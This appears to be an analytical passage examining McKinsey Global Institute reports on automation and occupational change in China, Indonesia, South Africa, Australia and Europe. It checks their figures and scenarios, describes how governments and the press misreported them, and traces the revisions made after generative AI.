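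The best-known figure in the McKinsey Global Institute's *Reskilling China* (2021) is that up to 220 million workers, or 30 percent of the workforce, may have to change occupation by 2030. That estimate is for the scenario with the fastest adoption of automation, while the estimate for the midpoint scenario is 45 million, or 6 percent. The body of the report includes both figures, but the opening summary has only the higher one, followed directly by an estimate of displaced hours from the midpoint scenario. Readers could easily assume that both estimates in the summary come from the same scenario.

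MGI estimates 158 million to 605 million transitions worldwide, with China accounting for 28 percent at the midpoint and 36 percent in the fastest scenario. Both estimates for China assume the step-up scenario for job creation. MGI had also raised its assumptions about automation since 2017, partly because technology had advanced and partly because it expected the pandemic to speed up adoption.

To see where the transitions might occur, MGI divided the workforce into six categories. In the midpoint scenario, demand between 2018 and 2030 falls by 40 million for manufacturing workers and by 70 million for construction and agricultural workers. It rises by 45 million for frontline service workers, such as sales staff and carers, by 20 million for skilled professionals, and by 9 million for "frontier innovators", who include scientists, computer engineers and executives. Demand for administrative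 office workers hardly changes, although the number of graduates hoping for such jobs has grown quickly.

The shrinking categories lose 110 million jobs, but only 45 million workers change occupation in the same scenario. Retirement probably explains much of the difference. MGI expected people who were already working or looking for work to make up three quarters of the 2030 workforce, and new entrants the rest. When an elderly farmer retires and a school-leaver takes a job in a hotel, employment shifts from farming to services without anyone changing occupation. The number of workers who change occupation also depends on how broad the categories are. A farm labourer who moves to a building site stays in the same category, even though the work is quite different.

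#### How MGI counted the displaced hours

The estimate of 516 billion displaced hours comes from a separate calculation, which sorts working time into five types of skill. The figures below are for the midpoint scenario, in billions of hours a year. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Skills | 2018 | Displaced | Added | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical and manual | 793 | −281 | +137 | 649 |
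| Basic cognitive | 221 | −92 | +67 | 196 |
| Higher cognitive | 271 | −83 | +85 | 273 |
| Social and emotional | 231 | −32 | +73 | 273 |
| Technological | 97 | −29 | +78 | 147 |
| Total | 1,614 | −516 | +440 | 1,538 |

MGI expressed the 516 billion hours as 87 days per worker. This matches the total divided by the 739 million workers projected for 2030 and by eight hours a day:

516 billion hours ÷ 739 million workers ÷ 8 hours = 87 days

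The 87 days are counted within a single working year, not over the whole period to 2030. The 2018 figures imply a working year of 2,080 hours, or 52 weeks of 40 hours, so the activities that would disappear fill about a third of it. The figure measures time spent on those activities, not time needed for retraining. Someone who loses 87 days of data entry might need a week or several years to learn the replacement tasks.

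The 516 billion displaced hours are equivalent to about 248 million full-time jobs at 2,080 hours a year. Only 45 million people change occupation in the same scenario, so most of the displaced work does not lead to such a change. By 2030, many workers would do different tasks under the same job title, or would have left the workforce.

The McKinsey Global Institute wrote that all 516 billion hours would need to be redeployed, but its figures show only 440 billion hours being added. The other 76 billion are a reduction in total working time. Of the hours added, 204 billion require physical or basic cognitive skills, and 236 billion require higher cognitive, social and technological skills. These 236 billion hours, or about 40 days a year per worker, are the better measure of the demand for more advanced skills. Physical and manual work would still take more hours than any other type of work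 in 2030.

#### Migrant workers

MGI paid particular attention to people who had moved from the countryside to work in cities. There were 291 million of them in 2019, and MGI projected 331 million in 2030 by extending recent growth. Under the *hukou* system of household registration, many cannot use the same schools, health care and training as registered city residents. They also tend to work long hours for low pay, so they have little time or money for courses. Only 3 million, or close to 1 percent of all migrant workers, took part in a vocational or technical programme in 2019, though MGI gave the share as about 2 percent.

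The report estimated that 22 to 40 percent of migrants' work could be automated by 2030, or 57 to 105 days a year per person. It argued that migrants are especially exposed because many work in factories and on building sites. The numbers do not clearly support this. If the range runs from the midpoint to the fastest scenario, as MGI's ranges often do, migrants would lose 57 days at the midpoint, compared with 87 for the average worker. But the text assigns the whole range to the fastest scenario, which makes the migrant figures hard to compare with the average.

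The two estimates may also measure different things. The 87 days could include work that disappears as the economy moves from manufacturing to services, although MGI attributes all of it to automation. There is a case for helping migrants even if they are no more exposed than others, because someone with no savings and no access to training will find it harder to change occupation.

#### Training for adults

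MGI's main recommendation was that China extend its education system, built for children and students, to the whole workforce. China had about 243 million students and 775 million workers. MGI said this expansion would triple the system's scope, although adding all the workers to the existing students would more than quadruple the number of learners. Enrolment in adult education courses that do not lead to a diploma had fallen from 44 million in 2015 to 37 million in 2019.

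One obstacle to training is that employers have little reason to pay for it if workers soon leave, because a competitor may then get the benefit. MGI cited a LinkedIn study in which Chinese workers born in the 1990s stayed in their first job for an average of 19 months, compared with 43 months for those born in the 1980s. MGI therefore suggested public subsidies and tax incentives, and pointed to Singapore, where the government gives citizens money to spend on courses of their choice.

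In a survey by the testing company TÜV Rheinland, about 36 percent of vocational schools said their instructors lacked practical experience in industry. MGI proposed that more than 80 percent of vocational teachers should have such experience, and that 300,000 companies should partner with vocational schools. It also proposed more routes from vocational schools to university, including a "3+4" model that combines three years of secondary school with four years of undergraduate study.

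Online courses would reach more than 900 million people, and short, recognised qualifications would let workers add skills without taking a full degree. The numbers are targets, not forecasts. MGI recommended testing the reforms in local pilots under a national group of ministries and experts. It acknowledged that the programme would need substantial investment, but did not say how the government, companies and workers should divide the cost.

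The proposals for online learning suit office workers better than the migrants MGI was most concerned about. Someone on a building site can take a lesson on a phone, but still needs free evenings to study and a way to replace wages lost during a longer course. Subsidies that cover only tuition would leave much of this problem unsolved.

Few official figures can be compared directly with the projections for China. The National Bureau of Statistics counted nearly 300 million migrant workers in 2024, about 9 million fewer than if the number had grown steadily from 291 million towards the projected 331 million. Total employment was about 734 million, already below the 739 million that MGI projected for 2030, though the bureau had revised its employment figures down after the 2020 census. Neither figure shows how many people changed occupation or whether those who did received any training.

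## How governments and the press used the reports, and how McKinsey revised them

### Governments

In February 2018 Indonesia's planning minister, Bambang Brodjonegoro, told a social security conference in Bali that the country would lose 45 million to 50 million jobs to economic disruption in the near future. He cited McKinsey as the source, according to a Kompas article translated as *New technologies will see loss of around 50 million jobs* (2018). That is about twice the figure of 23 million that McKinsey published for Indonesia the following year.

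Kompas did not name the study, so the source of the number is uncertain. The Indonesian report did not come out until a year and a half later, so the number may have come from MGI's global work of 2017. *Disrupted Development and the Future of Inequality in the Age of Automation* cites an MGI estimate from that year that existing technology could automate around half of all jobs in Indonesia. Half of the roughly 118 million people in work would be 59 million, which is a poor match for the minister's figure. If his figure did come from an estimate of this kind, either Brodjonegoro or Kompas turned a measure of automation potential into a forecast of lost jobs.

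The minister, Brodjonegoro, said the job losses would wipe out Indonesia's "demographic bonus", the extra growth a country can get while an unusually large share of its people are of working age. The 2019 report doesn't support this, since McKinsey expected job gains to exceed losses even in its low estimate. The report supports his other points, that disruption would also create jobs and that the planning agency should improve workers' skills.

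South Africa's government had a more formal occasion to use McKinsey's work in 2019, when President Cyril Ramaphosa set up and chaired the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution to advise the country on artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies. The government gazette of October 2020 contains the commission's *Summary Report and Recommendations* (2020) and a longer diagnostic report dated March 2020.

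The commission cited older and broader McKinsey research: a 2013 study of the internet in Africa, a briefing note on technology and jobs from 2016–17, and a 2018 report on skills. It cited the skills report for a nine-country survey in which 40 percent of employers gave lack of skills as the main reason for entry-level vacancies. Neither the commission's reference list nor its chapter on skills includes *The future of work in South Africa*, although McKinsey had published it six months before the date on the diagnostic report.

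The commission listed the share at risk of job loss as 47 percent of workers in the United States, 56 percent of jobs in South-East Asia and 9 percent of jobs in the OECD. The US figure matches the estimate by Frey and Osborne, and the OECD figure matches the one by Arntz and colleagues. These estimates are far apart mainly because the economists used different methods. The commission did not explain this, so a reader could conclude that American jobs are five times as exposed as those in the OECD as a whole.

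It is unclear whether official documents in Australia, the European Union, Japan or China drew on the reports. Agreement between a report and a government's policy is weak evidence of influence. For example, The Jakarta Post's *More jobs gained than lost in RI's move toward automation* (2019) noted that McKinsey's projections fitted President Joko Widodo's spending on infrastructure and support for manufacturing. But Widodo had endorsed the government's industrial road map, "Making Indonesia 4.0", the year before McKinsey's report came out.

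### The press and McKinsey's own summaries

Journalists usually reported the conditions McKinsey attached to its projections, such as retraining, at least in the body of the article. They were much less likely to say which scenario a number came from.

In South Africa, the coverage stayed close to McKinsey's wording. Bloomberg, ITWeb and BusinessTech all ran nearly the same sentence about technology tripling productivity growth and more than doubling the growth of income per person, which also appears in McKinsey's own article. Bloomberg's *South Africa Can Add 1.2 Million Jobs by 2030, McKinsey Says* (Sguazzin, 2019) reported that the gains would need "concerted action" from business, government, labour and education. It did not mention the 3.3 million jobs displaced, or that the whole net gain depended on occupations that do not yet exist. ITWeb's headline, *Digitisation to unlock 1.2m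 jobs, ease SA's unemployment woes* (Moyo, 2019), was less cautious than the article's opening, which used the phrase "could result in a net gain of up to 1.2 million".

The fullest account was BusinessTech's *The South African jobs that will likely be replaced by new tech* (2019), which compared the 3.3 million jobs displaced with 4.5 million potential new ones. In its worst case, another 900,000 jobs would be lost if existing trends in population and employment continued. McKinsey's researchers said the economy would need 1.7 million more workers with higher education, and that much of this demand would go unmet unless more students graduated. The net gain therefore depends on the education system as well as on investment.

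McKinsey sometimes described its findings less carefully than the journalists did. The promotional summary of *The future of work in South Africa* starts with "could" and "up to", but then states that digitisation "will create more jobs than it destroys". In an Indonesian newspaper column, Wibowo (2019), who ran McKinsey's Indonesian office and co-wrote the Indonesia report, said that the country "will have" a net gain of 4 million to 26 million jobs. The report's upper figure is 23 million, so 26 million looks like a slip. Wibowo also wrote that 30 percent of the tasks in 60 percent of jobs "are automated", although the model estimates only what could be automated.

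The headline on The Jakarta Post's *Jobs lost or gained?* (2019) described a "rosy outlook", but the first sentence made this conditional on Indonesians learning new skills. The newspaper linked the 10 million jobs of new kinds only to the highest estimate of the net gain, which avoided a confusion in McKinsey's summary. It supported the warning about skills with official data showing that only about 13 percent of employed Indonesians had a university degree, while some 41 percent had left education after elementary school.

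*Automation to create more jobs for Indonesia than it destroys by 2030* (Jakarta Globe, 2019) similarly said the gain depended on the government and companies managing automation well. It put the losses at "up to 23 million", treating the midpoint as a maximum, as McKinsey's own summary had done. A month earlier, *Workforce needs to step up game as interest in automation grows* (Iswara, 2019) said McKinsey "predicted" the loss of 800 million jobs by 2030. That figure is worldwide and comes from the fastest scenario in *Jobs lost, jobs gained*; the midpoint was about half as large.

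Chinese outlets, like MGI's own opening summary, reported the fastest scenario's 220 million changes of occupation in China and left out the midpoint scenario's 45 million, a number almost five times lower. Global Times' *220 million Chinese workers may need to transition between occupations* (2021) kept the words "up to" and "may" but, like the summary, mixed scenarios by following the 220 million with the midpoint's figure for displaced hours. The article also listed manufacturing, construction and farm workers among the groups for whom demand may increase by 27 or 28 percent, whereas MGI projected that demand for these workers would fall by 110 million.

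Other errors came from misreading the estimate that automation could take over 22 to 40 percent of migrants' work. *220 Million Chinese Workers May Need to Retrain to Find Jobs* (Dou, 2021) reported this as the share of migrants' *jobs* at risk. *Workers require lifelong learning opportunities* (2021), a 21st Century Business Herald editorial that China Daily published in English, reported it as the share of migrants among the 220 million, which would mean up to 88 million people. The editorial also changed "may need to" to "will have to", and used the figures to call for much higher public spending on rural education and training. The mistaken numbers make the need for that spending look more certain and precisely known than it is, though the case for it does not depend on them.

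Australian coverage made both the promise and the threat of automation look larger than McKinsey's report did. Computer Weekly's *Australia should embrace automation but be aware of downsides*, which covered a McKinsey event at the University of Technology Sydney, gave the full range for displaced jobs but only the highest estimates of the economic gain and of the number of people changing occupation. The university's vice-chancellor, Attila Brungs, repeated the rounded-up figures for unemployment and inequality from McKinsey's public summary.

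McKinsey promoted its Japanese report around the time of the Tokyo Olympics with the claim that Japan has "more jobs at risk of automation than any other country." This claim is harder to defend, because McKinsey's own projections of displaced jobs were higher for Indonesia and India. As a share of the labour force, Japan's figure is 25 percent, the same as Australia's at the midpoint. McKinsey may have meant automation potential rather than displaced jobs.

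### Independence and commercial interest

*A new future of work* (Hazan, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2024) includes MGI's standard statement on independence. According to the statement, no business, government or other institution commissions or pays for MGI's work, McKinsey's partners fund all of it, and MGI's directors and partners alone decide what it publishes. The statement covers the European and Chinese reports, but McKinsey's national offices, which sell advice to companies and governments, published the other four.

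MGI accepts help from companies. Google wrote in June 2020 that it had "collaborated" with MGI on the European study, and it released an interactive map to go with the report. LinkedIn, whose research MGI cited in the Chinese report, may also have contributed to the European one. A company can supply data or expertise without paying for a study, so Google's account does not contradict MGI's statement.

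Google nevertheless had a stake in the subject, as a developer of artificial intelligence and a provider of digital training. In the same post, it told readers that automation was "not the threat to jobs that some people fear" and promoted its free courses, which it said had drawn 300 percent more people in the first weeks of lockdown. But Google summarized the findings fairly completely, including how many people might have to change occupation or learn new skills, and warned that the benefits would be uneven across regions.

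McKinsey also has a commercial interest in the findings. The Indonesian report recommends a McKinsey training centre. In the summary of the South African report, McKinsey tells companies that technology could raise profit margins by 15 percent in mining and two percentage points in retail if they move quickly. A sceptic could argue that almost any dramatic result suits a consultancy, because clients have a reason to seek help if they expect large job losses and to invest if they expect large gains.

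McKinsey's commercial interest gave it a motive to exaggerate, but that doesn't prove it did. Its researchers published most of the assumptions needed to check their figures, and their later estimates of occupational change are mostly lower than the early ones, which would be surprising if they were only trying to raise alarm. The commercial interest better explains the choice of headline numbers, such as the fast scenarios in the Australian and Chinese summaries.

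### The Australian revision

McKinsey revised its Australian estimates after generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, became widely available. The table compares the old and new results for Australia and Europe.

| | Original study | Revised study |
|---|---|---|
| Australia: hours existing technology could automate | 44% | 62% |
| Australia: potential by 2030 | 63% | 79–98% |
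| Australia: automated by 2030, midpoint | 25% | about 25% |
| Australia: workers changing occupation | 1.8–5 million | up to 1.3 million |
| Europe: automated by 2030, midpoint | just over 20% | about 27% |
| Europe: workers changing occupation | 21 million | up to 12 million, in ten countries |

The automation potential rose sharply, but the share of hours that McKinsey expects to be automated by 2030 hardly changed, even though McKinsey found that generative AI added eight percentage points. McKinsey measured those eight points against a new estimate without generative AI, which must have been about 17 percent. Its projection for all other technologies had therefore fallen from 25 percent to about 17, and generative AI made up the difference. The shorter time left until 2030 and slow adoption since 2019 may each explain part of the fall.

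The published range again includes the slow scenario, which was missing from the 2019 headline, and now runs from 2 percent to just above 50 percent.

Much of the apparent steep drop in the number of people changing occupation comes from the shorter period and the choice of scenario. The new estimate covers eight years, 2022 to 2030, and equals about 160,000 people a year. The old range covered roughly twelve years and equals 150,000 a year at the low end and more than 400,000 at the high end. McKinsey's new annual figure is close to its old low estimate, and the headline no longer includes the fast scenario.

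Generative AI changed the kind of work exposed to automation. In 2019 McKinsey expected the strongest effects in regional areas and manual occupations. It now finds the largest increases in exposure in education, professional services and finance, and among better-paid workers in cities. Even so, people in the lowest-paid fifth of jobs are five times as likely to have to change occupation as those in the highest-paid fifth. The two findings are compatible because demand for professionals is growing. A lawyer may hand many tasks to software and still have plenty of work, but if clerks lose the same share of their tasks, employers may need fewer of them.

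McKinsey also calculated that, if displaced workers move into other work, automation would raise output per worker by 0.2 percent a year in its slow scenario and 4.1 percent at the midpoint. It considers the higher figure unlikely, since it is up to four times the recent rate of growth. But that figure follows from automating a quarter of working time and redeploying the workers, so if it is unlikely, it is also unlikely that both will happen by 2030.

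### The European revisions

*A new future of work* updated the European estimates in May 2024. It found that machines could take over about 27 percent of working hours by 2030 and that up to 12 million people might have to change occupation (McKinsey, 2024). The 2020 report had put that number at 21 million, but the new one covers only the United Kingdom and nine EU countries, and Hazan and colleagues did not scale the results up to the whole of Europe.

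The ten countries have roughly three quarters of Europe's workers. If the rest of Europe is similar, 12 million becomes about 16 million, or 2 million a year between 2022 and 2030. The original 21 million works out to 2.1 million a year over the ten years that Google gave as the study period. Differences in coverage and time period therefore explain almost all of the apparent fall of more than 40 percent.

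Generative AI is one of several changes behind the new European estimate. Hazan and colleagues also added the move to net-zero emissions, online shopping, remote work and rising education levels to the factors that shape demand for labour. They started from 2022, after the pandemic had moved many people into other work. They did not publish a European estimate without generative AI, which would have separated its effect on occupational change from the effects of the other changes.

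The researchers also moved the midpoint from the bottom of the headline range, where it was in McKinsey's 2019 Australian report, to the top of the European range, as the "faster" scenario. The European "slower" scenario is halfway between the midpoint and the slowest case. They made this change because reaching the midpoint by 2030 would require people to change occupation much faster than they did before the pandemic. With the revised Australian figures, about 14 percent of hours would be automated in a slower scenario defined the same way.

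Twelve million changes of occupation would be double the pre-pandemic pace. Hazan and colleagues argue that Europe can cope, because about 3 percent of its working population left their occupational category between 2019 and 2022, more than three times the usual rate. This is some evidence of flexibility, but the surge was temporary and included people who moved by choice, so it does not show that an office clerk whose occupation is shrinking could qualify for a growing one.

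The McKinsey Global Institute published its next European study, *Agents, robots, and us*, on 12 May 2026, according to McKinsey's *Human skills in the age of automation*. It covers the same ten countries and estimates that existing technology could automate 58 percent of working hours. Software "agents" could do 44 percent and robots 14 percent. The institute's American study with the same main title looked at whole workflows as well as single activities and put the US figure at 57 percent.

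The 58 percent is an estimate of automation potential, so it cannot be compared with the 27 percent from 2024, which is expected adoption by 2030. McKinsey had already estimated a potential of 62 percent for Australia using the technology of 2023. Machines became more capable between the two estimates, so the lower European figure must reflect a different mix of occupations, a change of method or both. It does not mean that European work is harder to automate.

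MGI stresses that the estimate is not a forecast of job losses, and its survey shows how far use can lag behind potential. Nearly 90 percent of companies report using AI regularly, but fewer than 40 percent see measurable results. According to MGI, this is because most firms add AI to single tasks without changing the rest of the process, so delays elsewhere cancel out the time saved.

In its 2026 study, the McKinsey Global Institute estimates economic value instead of jobs lost and gained, with up to $1.9 trillion by 2030 at the midpoint and about $1.1 trillion if adoption is more gradual. It also finds that about three quarters of the skills European employers ask for are useful in both automatable and non-automatable work. This approach suits a technology that changes many jobs without removing them, but the study does not update the 2024 figure of 12 million people changing occupation,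 although AI has advanced a great deal since then.

The Japanese report does not seem to have a comparable successor. The 2019–2021 estimates for Indonesia, South Africa and China also predate generative AI. If the European results are a guide, the largest changes would be in office work. Revised figures might therefore rise less in Indonesia, where more people work on farms and building sites, than they did in Australia.
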